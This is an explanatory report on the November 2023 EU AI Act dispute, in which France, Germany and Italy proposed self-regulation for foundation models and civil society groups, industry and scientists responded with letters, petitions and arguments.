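# Civil society letters against dropping foundation-model rules from the EU AI Act, November 2023

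## The November 2023 dispute over foundation models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and in the autumn of 2023 the negotiators hoped to finish it by the end of the year. In November the talks stalled over foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks by their developers or by customers. The best-known example was OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of these models to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Rights groups, consumer organisations, authors' associations and scientists protested.

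The Commission drafts EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, must both adopt the same text. The Parliament and the Council each settle their own position first. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed meetings called "trilogues", with technical meetings in between. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022, according to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023). The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, as the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports.

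Spain negotiated for the governments because it held the Council's rotating presidency until the end of December 2023. It could offer only what a qualified majority would back, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block a text.

### Rules for a model with no single use

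The Commission's draft set rules according to how an AI system is used. Software that ranks job applicants is a "high-risk system" and has the strictest duties, while a spam filter has almost none. A foundation model does not fit this scheme because the same model can write advertising copy, summarise a medical file or rank applicants, and its developer may not know which use a customer intends.

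The 2021 draft had no rules for foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how the Council filled the gap. Slovenia's presidency added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. France's presidency then added duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems, although France later led the resistance to foundation-model rules in November 2023. The Czech presidency proposed applying all the high-risk duties to such AI.

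The Parliament put duties on the model itself, before anyone builds a product on it. Under Article 28b of the European Parliament's amendments, the provider of a foundation model had to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on sources and bias;
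- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them throughout development;
- reduce energy use and waste, and make consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- set up a quality management system;
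- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The rules had no size threshold and no exemption for open-source models.

*Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by the European AI Forum, a federation of AI companies, describes a three-tier plan that Spain circulated before the trilogue of 24 October. The plan included transparency duties for all foundation models, further duties for "very capable" ones above a threshold of computing power, and a third set for general-purpose systems with very many users. The Council of the European Union recorded that the meeting ended without agreement on the subject. Kohn and van Neerven nonetheless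 write that a tiered deal seemed within reach by then, since the Parliament had given up its uniform rules for all models.

On 5 November Spain presented a legal text under which all providers would document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess systemic risks and accept audits. Two days later Spain added a proposal on supervision. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate and enforce some of these duties, and could demand access to a model. The main dispute at that point was over who would define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act.

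### The breakdown and the non-paper

On 9 November, opposition to any rules for foundation models surfaced in the Council's telecommunications working party, a group of national officials. Kohn and van Neerven date the Parliament's walk-out to the same meeting. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) places it at a technical trilogue on Friday 10 November and attributes it to the Spanish Presidency no longer having a clear negotiating mandate. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. The following week, he told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that on that Friday he would have put the chance of the law passing at "maybe 0% or 10%" (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

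The technical teams planned to meet again on 14 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, suggesting on 15 November that the dispute could be resolved by taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future AI body and to implementing acts. He added that this was not the outcome he wanted. On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a "non-paper", an informal position document. The news site Euractiv reported it the next day in *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), which quoted an anonymous parliamentary official calling it "a declaration of war".

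In the two-page paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments of Italy, France and Germany start from the principle that the Act regulates applications of AI and "not the technology as such". They distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems, meaning products that someone can put to a specific use, and accept rules for the systems. For the models, they reject "un-tested norms" and any two-tier approach, and propose "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The codes could follow the principles of the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries had just agreed a voluntary code for AI developers, and Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes.

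The narrow mandatory part would require each developer to publish a model card, a technical data sheet that explains how the model works and its capabilities and limits. The governments' examples of its contents, taken from existing industry practice, are the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies, and security tests by "red teams" who attack the model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could check the cards and help write guidelines. Companies could report a developer's breaches to that body, which should make suspected violations public. The proposal keeps part of Article 28b's duty to disclose but drops its duties to reduce risks and to control training data.

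Under the non-paper, no sanctions would apply at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, a sanction system "could" follow if developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements, the breaches were reported, and the developers failed to correct them. An impact assessment would also have to determine the best response first. This system would not penalise a developer whose model card accurately described a dangerous model. Since the Act would have contained no penalties for model developers, adding them later would probably have required new legislation.

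Early press reports described the proposal slightly differently. The Reuters story in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) described commitments that were voluntary but binding on both large and small companies. Apart from the duty to publish a model card, the non-paper does not explain how a code could be both self-regulation and mandatory.

### Two compromises and a failed meeting

The Commission had a compromise text ready by 19 November. Kohn and van Neerven report that it kept the tiers and softened the duties. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term also used in the law the EU later adopted. All providers would document their models in model cards. Models with "systemic risk", at first measured by computing power, would face additional monitoring. Non-binding codes of practice would spell out the details, and the text did not mention sanctions. The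 Commission took the cards and the codes from the three governments but kept the second tier that they had ruled out.

On 21 November, Table.Media saw no prospect of a qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules on the models, while the non-paper had met with rejection in the Parliament. Voss, who was from the centre-right and not a natural opponent of industry, wrote that the Parliament could not accept it. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quotes his view that even minimum standards for self-regulation had to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties.

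Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes the counter-proposal that Parliament developed in the following days. The MEPs would accept a code of conduct if it came with some basic obligations, such as giving technical information to the companies that build on a model. For models with systemic risk, they wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental impact. A new AI Office could examine the documentation and evaluate the model. The criteria for classifying models could change with the technology, and models for basic research could stay outside the Act. The proposal differed greatly from Article 28b, since most of that article's duties would now apply only to models with systemic risk.

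The Council still thought this went too far. At the technical meeting on 27 November, the Presidency made clear that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, and the negotiators made no progress.

The text that Spain sent to the member states' ambassadors the next day was more detailed than that suggests. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) would require all providers of general-purpose AI models to evaluate their models, document them, inform downstream companies, respect copyright reservations and publish a summary of training content. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The text presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations,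 and that it has a significant market impact if it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU. Either property would place a model in the systemic-risk class, though its provider could contest this. Providers who follow an approved code of practice would be presumed to comply, and those who do not would have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Unlike the non-paper, the text puts the duties themselves in the law.

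Table.Media reported that when the ambassadors discussed the file on 1 December, France still held to "regulated self-regulation", while other governments were somewhat more flexible. The last planned trilogue was on 6 December. Belgium would take over the presidency in January and European elections were due in June. Kohn and van Neerven reckoned that this left until about February to save the law.

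### The case for self-regulation

The governments' central argument was that a model causes harm only when someone uses it, and that the Act already covered the dangerous uses. DailyAI, citing Reuters, quotes the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, as saying that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top. On 23 November, the German digital industry association Bitkom argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that a model's provider can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of what others build on it. If so, a legal duty to mitigate "reasonably foreseeable" risks would be either empty or impossible to meet.

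The European AI Forum objected to using training compute as a yardstick because it has no fixed relation to risk, needs constant updating and is easy to get around. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement of 23 November from 33 digital industry associations, likewise argues that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact". The German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had already written to the negotiators against two-tier regulation, as Table.Media reported on 17 November. The difficulty of measurement is a serious objection to the Spanish plan, but it does not apply to Article 28b, which had no threshold, and it gives no reason to drop binding duties that apply to every model alike.

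Another argument concerned competitiveness. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that 8 percent of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75 percent for 2030, and that a firm of 50 people could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single AI product. But exempting the model's developer would not lower those costs, which come from putting an AI-enabled product on the market under the Act. If the developer withholds information, the small firm's costs probably rise.

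Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models judged that each disclosure duty would impose "minimal" or "some" cost, because developers already collect most of the information for their own purposes (Stanford CRFM, 2023). The estimate excludes legal staff, and the researchers declined to estimate costs for the stricter tier. They asked developers who complained of the burden to say which items were onerous, but industry mostly did not do so in its statements that month.

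The tiered plan would also have put its heaviest duties mainly on American companies, which makes the governments' opposition to tiers harder to explain by competitiveness alone. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* repeats an explanation from Reuters that customers might trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the big ones. The non-paper does not make this argument.

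Industry was less united than the number of letters suggests, and firms that buy models had different interests from firms that sell them. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 heads of large companies, opposed stricter obligations for foundation models on 24 November, but wanted the law to make their providers share information on data, parameters and tests with downstream users. The German AI Association (2023), with more than 400 member firms, backed the three governments on 30 November and rejected tiers. It also warned that companies using a poorly documented model in a high-risk product carry a liability they cannot manage, and it asked for a clear list of minimum requirements for model developers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, according to Stanford CRFM, wanted requirements on foundation models outright.

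### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the lobbying

Two start-ups that sold models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, were behind much of the national debate. The IAPP reports that France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt companies such as Mistral. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the U-turn to pressure from national AI companies, as does Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers. Meyer notes in *Fortune* that SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and that Cédric O, a close ally of President Macron and his digital minister until 2022, led Mistral's lobbying.

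In writing, Aleph Alpha was less opposed to regulation than its reputation suggested. On 24 October it had joined the European AI Forum's statement, which rejected compute thresholds but proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. Developers who published their models and risk documentation would have had no further duties. Developers of closed models would have faced outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. These proposals went considerably further than those in the non-paper three and a half weeks later.

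In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, writes that O played a key role in pushing the French government to oppose regulation, and that the two start-ups gave unexpected support to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By his organisation's count, corporate interests accounted for 66 percent of MEPs' meetings on AI in 2023 up to that point, against 56 percent in 2019–22, and for 86 percent of those held by senior Commission officials. These figures do not cover meetings with ministers in Paris, Berlin and Rome, where the three governments settled their position. His group also published Google's October 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which cautions against a multi-tier framework and recommends rejecting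 the tier for widely used systems.

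## What EDRi, Access Now, BEUC, Amnesty and AlgorithmWatch asked for

Rights and consumer groups also lobbied on the AI Act, but most had priorities other than foundation models. In November 2023, EDRi (European Digital Rights), a network of digital-rights organisations, and Access Now, an international digital-rights group, focused on police and border uses of AI. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, had asked for rules on all generative AI in October, before the non-paper existed. Amnesty International criticised the three governments by name, then asked mainly for limits on surveillance. Of the five, only AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin and Zurich, published a detailed criticism of the foundation-model text under negotiation.

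### The July statement of 150 organisations

The rights groups' common position dates from 12 July 2023, early in the trilogues. Thirteen organisations drafted it, including EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty and AlgorithmWatch. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) gives the number of signatories as 150. BEUC is not on the published list.

Access Now's *civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* contains 18 demands addressed to the EU institutions together. Eight concern people affected by AI, who should, for example, be able to complain to a national authority. Another eight concern surveillance by police, migration and security authorities, beginning with a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. The last two are about lobbying by large technology companies, and the final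 one concerns general-purpose AI. The groups want providers of general-purpose AI to have "a clear set of obligations" under the Act, so that smaller providers and users do not carry duties better suited to the original developers.

The groups do not say which obligations they are asking for. The Parliament had adopted Article 28b four weeks earlier, but they do not mention it. Their stated reason concerns the division of work between companies, and some of the industry associations that bought models gave much the same reason in November. Their warning about a shift to "self-regulation" concerns a different provision, a proposed filter in Article 6 that would let developers decide for themselves whether their systems counted as high-risk.

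Sarah Chander, who led the coalition's work on the Act, published an opinion piece the same day, *All eyes on EU* (Chander, 2023). She called the rules on police surveillance "the heart of the issue". Human Rights Watch likewise introduced the statement by listing surveillance, impact assessments and remedies, and covered general-purpose AI only under "other safeguards", without naming it.

### The joint letter of 29 November

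The coalition's later letters followed the same order of priorities. On 23 October, the day before a trilogue, a group of organisations wrote to the Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. They called it essential that the Act regulate AI in law enforcement, migration and national security (Amnesty International, *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections*, 2023).

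On 29 November, EDRi and Access Now signed a letter to the member states' representatives in the Council, eleven days after the non-paper and a week before the 6 December trilogue. Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) lists 15 signatories. EDRi's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) and the European Network Against Racism's *Council risks failing human rights in the EU AI Act Trialogues* (2023) list 16. The European Network Against Racism links to a file dated 28 November.

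EDRi summarises the demands as:

- a complete ban on identifying people remotely by their biometric data in public places, together with bans on other unacceptable police uses of AI;
- an end to arbitrary carve-outs for the police, border authorities and security services;
- public accountability for how anyone uses the riskiest systems.

The letter does not mention foundation models, general-purpose AI or codes of conduct. When the signatories write that the Act's credibility is "hanging by a thread", they are referring to secrecy about police and migration systems. In the context of that month, the line is easy to misread as a reference to self-regulation by model developers.

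The signatories must have known about the dispute when they made this omission. AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty, which both signed the letter, had commented publicly on the foundation-model deadlock in the preceding nine days. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, another signatory, had also done so, attacking self-regulation on 22 November in *Regression to self-regulation means the EU AI Act will fail* (Shrishak, 2023). EDRi and Access Now appear to have published no separate statement on foundation models that month.

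Division of labour may explain this. Many others were already writing about foundation models, while on policing the Council was far from the coalition's position and the Parliament was under pressure to give way. But one list could cover both subjects. In *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the EU AI Act* (2023), Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, asked that November for a ban on predictive policing and for stronger oversight of foundation models through a tiered approach.

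The coalition knew that the question was open. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, an undated progress report from the second half of 2023, opens by listing the regulation of foundation models among the "vital issues" at stake. It then covers thirteen other subjects, from national security to accessibility, without returning to the models. On 8 December, with the last trilogue still running, EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty and AlgorithmWatch joined a letter from 70 groups and 34 experts. The letter, in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), is again entirely about police, migration and security uses.

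Even the coalition's own assessment of the finished law, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), does not consider whether providers of general-purpose models received the clear obligations the groups had demanded in July. It compares the Act with the groups' demands, but discusses these models only in connection with energy consumption.

None of this is support for the three governments. The July demand for obligations under the Act is hard to reconcile with codes of conduct without sanctions. But the demand was minor, and EDRi and Access Now did not press it in their joint letters when the governments tried to remove the rules.

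### BEUC and the case for covering every company

BEUC was much more specific about generative AI in its position paper of 25 July 2023, *AI and Generative AI*, which came out shortly after the coalition's statement. According to Mangin, in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, BEUC wanted specific rules for these systems even outside high-risk settings. It wanted deployers to monitor the effects on consumers throughout a system's life. It also wanted risk assessments to be published, with a short, less technical version for consumers, and a ban on marketing any system with a detected risk that nobody could mitigate.

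On 2 October, Ursula Pachl and Maryant Fernandez of BEUC repeated the main demand in a letter to policy-makers. They made four recommendations. The first was to remove the Article 6 filter, which the rights coalition also opposed, and the others concerned emotion recognition, generative AI and consumers' rights to complain and seek redress. They asked the negotiators to follow the Parliament's approach in Article 28b and apply it to all generative AI systems. They argued that if the rules covered only high-risk uses, the Act would hardly regulate ChatGPT or similar chatbots such as Replika.

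This argument anticipates the governments' principle that the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. A person chatting with a bot at home can be misled or manipulated even though that use is not on the high-risk list. The argument is weaker against the non-paper itself, because the governments accepted rules for systems. ChatGPT, a system in their terms, could have been subject to binding rules while GPT-4, the model underneath, needed only a model card. BEUC's letter does not distinguish systems from models, so it gives no separate reason for regulating the model.

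Pachl and Fernandez also reject rules that bind only "Big Tech or gatekeepers". They write that it makes no difference to a consumer whether a large or a small company caused the harm, and that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently. By 23 October, leaked documents for the next day's trilogue had made this their main worry. BEUC's *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) calls the proposed way of sorting systems "unclear and complex". BEUC fears that only systems from very large companies would face adequate rules, while many others would face weak transparency requirements. Pachl added that there would be no second chance to get the law right.

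Mangin reports in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations* that, on the same day, some fifteen start-up associations sent an open letter criticising the same plans. They too complained of uncertainty, but they considered the obligations too heavy rather than too light. BEUC and the three governments both opposed a split between large and small developers, but the governments wanted light rules for all developers, while BEUC wanted the Parliament's rules.

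BEUC does not appear to have published anything on the non-paper in November. Its recorded demands predate the non-paper by nearly four weeks, and its next public judgement was a press release on 9 December, *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), which called the final deal "underwhelming". Listing BEUC among the non-paper's opponents therefore relies on an inference from its October position. That inference is safe, since a code without sanctions falls far short of Article 28b.

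### Amnesty's criticism of the three governments

Amnesty responded directly to the non-paper on 27 November with *France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* (2023), a statement issued under the name of its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, alone. She told the three governments not to undermine the Act by giving in to industry's claims about heavy-handed regulation. She called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had used for years to avoid accountability and binding rules.

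The words "foundation models" occur only in the introductory sentence, where Amnesty explains what she is responding to. Her own examples of harm are mass surveillance, policing, welfare distribution and borders. Her specific demands concern the same areas:

- a stop to using or exporting facial recognition and other tools of mass or discriminatory surveillance;
- strict public transparency and accountability for AI used by police, migration and national security authorities.

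She also wanted the three governments to stop delaying the talks, and she wanted the protections to become law before the EU's mandate ended in 2024.

The negotiators could have met every one of these demands and still left foundation models governed only by codes of conduct. Callamard opposed self-regulation, but she was more immediately concerned that a dispute over models might stop the whole law from passing, including the protections Amnesty had campaigned for. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), published on 29 November, reported her statement alongside the governments' rejection of "un-tested norms" for models such as GPT-4, so readers could easily have mistaken it for a demand about those models.

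### AlgorithmWatch's five objections

AlgorithmWatch published its opinion piece, *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), on 20 November, two days after the three governments circulated the non-paper. The piece had no co-signatories and was addressed to the EU institutions in general. In it, AlgorithmWatch accuses Germany, France and Italy of being willing to let the negotiations collapse, presumably to protect companies like Aleph Alpha and Mistral. It also says some member states want to exempt generative AI from any kind of regulation. That overstates the non-paper, which kept a compulsory model card.

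Most of the piece is about the Spanish presidency's compromise, under which only "high-impact" models would have the stricter duties. AlgorithmWatch's first objection is that Spain's definition of these models creates legal uncertainty. The definition relied on large amounts of training data, "advanced complexity", and capabilities well above the average, and a developer could not tell from these whether a model qualified. AlgorithmWatch wanted better criteria, whereas DIGITALEUROPE made a similar complaint three days later as part of industry's case against the rules.

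The most important objection is that computing power and data volume do not measure a model's effect on society, safety or fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch wanted the Commission and the AI Office to develop other benchmarks with help from social scientists, humanities scholars, civil society and affected communities. It did not propose a benchmark of its own, which is a gap. A regulator can check the computing power behind a model before release, but much of the harm to society becomes visible only once people use it. So some technical proxy is hard to avoid if stricter duties are to apply from the start.

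AlgorithmWatch also disputes the assumption that size causes systemic risk. It argues that a large model may become safer through better performance and carefully chosen training data, and that a malicious user can do great damage with an average model. The point about average models is sound, but it is a better argument for stronger basic duties for all models than against extra duties for the largest.

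The fourth objection concerns the companies and other professional users that build on a model. AlgorithmWatch found that the Spanish text focused on good conduct by the original provider and failed to divide responsibility properly between the provider and these users. A provider could even disclaim responsibility for later uses in its terms of service, as long as it made reasonable efforts to detect abuse. AlgorithmWatch expected such efforts to be a "paper tiger" because a successful model may have so many customers.

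Spain's plan would have delayed monitoring systemic risks until models became more powerful. AlgorithmWatch thought this distracted from existing problems: the unchecked use of personal data, the reinforcement of inequality, the exploitation of data workers and environmental harm.

Its alternative was to assign duties along the value chain, the series of companies that take a model from training to final use. The provider decides on training data, labour conditions and energy use, and the deployer decides what the model does in a particular setting. Each would answer for its own "sphere of influence". This partly meets Bitkom's objection that a provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do, because the provider would not be solely responsible.

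The details are in an earlier paper, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which followed a July workshop with academics and other campaigners at the University of Amsterdam. Among its recommendations for the Act were:

- fundamental rights impact assessments by both providers and deployers, repeated over the system's whole life, with sanctions for those who fail to carry them out;
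- publication of the assessments by providers and at least by high-risk deployers, and independent audits of them;
- scrutiny by regulators of the contract terms that providers impose on their customers;
- rights for affected people that they could enforce against any company in the chain.

The paper had stated in September that self-regulatory initiatives could not replace democratically made rules. In November AlgorithmWatch nonetheless commented on how the codes of conduct would be written. Under the Spanish proposal, developers of high-impact models would have met in a forum to discuss best practices and draft voluntary codes. AlgorithmWatch wanted the forum to include deployers, and it objected to the absence of regulators, civil society organisations, representatives of affected groups and the researchers who test models for weaknesses.

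AlgorithmWatch opposed both the exemption and the compromise then on offer. It accepted that duties could vary with a model's impact, which BEUC had not suggested, and said it would be "reckless" to let the Act fail. By the time AlgorithmWatch's piece appeared, the Commission had prepared its own compromise, but the central objection applied to that text too, because it again used computing power as the measure.

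## Other letters and campaigns against self-regulation

In the ten days after AlgorithmWatch's piece, other groups wrote to the three governments or to the negotiators opposing the exemption itself. Most of their letters are short and do little more than ask the governments to drop it. The fuller arguments come from the scientists who wrote to the German government and from two policy groups, the Future of Life Institute and Open Future.

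### Letters to Berlin, Rome and Paris

Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, the earliest dated letter, is from 21 November and addresses Chancellor Olaf Scholz, two of his ministers and Germany's representatives in the EU. The network represents 15 associations with 16,500 authors and translators in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. On 24 November it issued an English version that also addressed Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni. The network's online petition based on that version, *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation* (2023), gathered 4,265 supporters, 3,640 of them in Germany.

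The authors wanted the governments to return to binding law, though they did not mention Article 28b. They complained that developers had built models from books and personal data taken without consent, and that the three countries planned no sanctions for copyright or data protection violations. The complaint about sanctions was overstated, because copyright and data protection law would have bound developers with or without the AI Act. The narrower risk was that the exemption would remove the summary of copyrighted training material, which would have helped authors use those laws.

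On 27 November, DOT Europe (2023) and five other technology associations took the opposite view, pointing out that Article 4 of the Copyright Directive already lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining. But an author who cannot find out what a model was trained on will struggle to show that its developer ignored the opt-out.

The Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights group, sent the letter to Rome with five other groups: The Good Lobby, Privacy Network, StraLI, Period Think Tank and Gender & Policy Insights. Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, posted on the Hermes Center's site on 24 November, reports that the letter went to members of the Italian government and Parliament and to Italy's permanent representatives in the EU. The groups wanted Italy to abandon its joint position with France and Germany. They argued that those two countries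 were protecting their own technology companies, whereas Italy had many open-source firms and should support them. However, Article 28b made no exception for open-source models, so it would have been an awkward way to support those firms.

AI4People, a European institute for AI ethics, wrote to Macron, Meloni and Scholz on 26 November. The lead signatories were AI4People's first chairman, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and its president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini. Davies, in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, describes a letter with the same date and addressees but credits it to Atomium, a science, media and democracy organisation. Atomium founded AI4People, so the two are almost certainly the same letter. Davies quotes its warning that companies left to regulate themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety and ethical concerns". AI4People's covering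 statement, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), is more specific than the other letters to the governments about what should replace self-regulation. In it, AI4People defends the Parliament's full proposal, particularly the part on foundation models.

Two days later, an international group of scientists appealed to the German government. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. Jascha Bareis, who studies technology policy at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, dates the letter to 28 November in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) and quotes its prediction that an Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure". Bareis also wrote a mailing-list post, titled *Help against watering down the AI act!*, asking fellow researchers to sign a petition on the website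 where the letter appeared.

In a statement of 29 November, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities also opposed taking foundation models out of the Act in favour of self-regulation. The authorities are public bodies, so their statement was not part of the civil society campaign. According to Table.Media, they expected the change to create legal uncertainty that would unsettle citizens and companies.

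### The Avaaz letter and petition

Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation, had by far the most public support. *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights* is a joint letter to the trilogue participants from Avaaz and eleven other groups, including the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory, AI Forensics and the Future of Life Institute. The letter is undated, but the signatories expected a decision "in two weeks", which suggests they wrote it around 22 November.

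They demanded that everyone who uses a high-risk system, including private companies, be required to assess its impact on fundamental rights first, as in Article 29a of the Parliament's text. They also demanded that the negotiators resist any suggestion that voluntary codes are "sufficient to regulate general-purpose AI models". The letter does not specify what duties the developers of these models should have.

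The signatories claimed the backing of nearly 240,000 Europeans, and the petition page later gave a figure above 250,000. Because the petition covered both demands, the total does not measure support for rules on models alone. The two demands are also slightly at odds. Avaaz and its partners recommended impact assessments partly because these examine an actual use, which is easier to test. That reasoning is close to the three governments' principle that the risk lies in the application.

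### Who can fix a flawed model

According to Computable, the scientists' main argument was that only the provider knows a model's training data, safeguard design and likely weak points, and that nobody will reduce the risks if the provider does not. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, develops the point by arguing that biased training data leads to more discriminatory output whatever a product developer does later. It also notes that OpenAI and others sell access to their models, and so already treat them as products. This gives a reason, missing from BEUC's October letter, to regulate the model separately from the chatbot.

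Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made the same case at the Science Media Center Germany's press briefing on 7 December 2023. She used the analogy of a mountain spring contaminated with lead, saying it makes little sense to force every household to fit a filter and leave the spring alone. She wanted action both at the source and downstream. She answered the industry's objection that a developer cannot foresee every use by saying that a technology with unforeseeable risks would be high-risk by definition.

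In October, Bitkom (2023) had asked legislators to place each requirement on whoever can best control the risk, and to have providers supply technical documentation. This industry principle also partly supports rules for models, because only the developer can clean the training data or test the model before release. The scientists' "only" still goes too far, since a company that builds a recruitment tool can test it on its own applicants, filter the output or switch to another model. The Future of Life Institute accepts that such companies must deal with the risks of their particular use. The argument therefore supports duties on data, testing and security at model level, but does not make the developer responsible for everything that happens afterwards.

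### Who bears the cost

The scientists were especially worried about small and medium-sized companies, which could not afford the liability and compliance costs of building on an unsafe model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also objected that the three governments would regulate applications but exempt the most powerful models. Bareis writes that the governments' proposal shifts "all compliance and liability costs" from the largest AI companies to the businesses and public agencies that use their models. This overstates the shift, because companies using AI for high-risk purposes would have had duties under every version of the Act. A poorly documented model would, however, have made those duties more expensive to meet.

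The industry conceded a good deal on this point. DOT Europe and its partners wanted the Act itself to create a mechanism for passing on information about a model's capabilities and limits. The German AI Association broadly supported the three governments, but one of its arguments weakened their case. It argued that if documentation is poor, customers will prefer developers rich enough to promise cover against legal claims, and these developers will gain market power. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies the governments hoped to help, were less likely than Google or Microsoft to be able to offer such cover.

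DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) instead proposes that the Act let companies divide the responsibilities among themselves. This may work well between two large firms, but a firm of 50 people that buys access from OpenAI will probably have to take the contract it is offered.

At the December briefing, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, cited a new estimate by The Future Society, a policy non-profit, of what developers would spend to comply with rules like the Parliament's. The estimate was about 1 percent of the cost of developing a leading model, which was itself roughly €60 million. Compliance would therefore cost about €600,000, which gives a well-funded developer little reason to leave Europe. The estimate covers models trained with at least 10^24 operations, so it is little help in judging the effect on small developers, for whom fixed legal costs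 are a greater burden.

### Codes that companies can leave

Hacker and the Future of Life Institute both cited X, formerly Twitter, in arguing against self-regulation. X had left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2023, and the Commission had no power to stop it. Avaaz and its partners added that social media platforms had made significant changes only once the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required them to assess and reduce the harms of their services.

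The comparison with X is good but not exact. The non-paper's governance body could have checked the model cards, so Bareis is wrong that there would have been no external check. But the non-paper proposed no sanctions at first, so a developer who ignored the code risked only bad publicity, which had not kept X in the disinformation code. DOT Europe's group favoured a "co-regulatory process" in which companies and outside experts would inform the rules. That might help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would not deal with a company that refuses to take part.

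The Future of Life Institute also thought that model cards would change little. Google researchers had introduced them in 2019, and developers already used them widely. Developers fill in the cards themselves, without outside verification. The institute preferred the Parliament's technical documentation, which would also cover data sources, foreseeable risks, countermeasures and test results. But developers would write that too, so the added detail does not solve the problem of self-assessment. The institute's demand for compulsory external testing comes closer to solving it.

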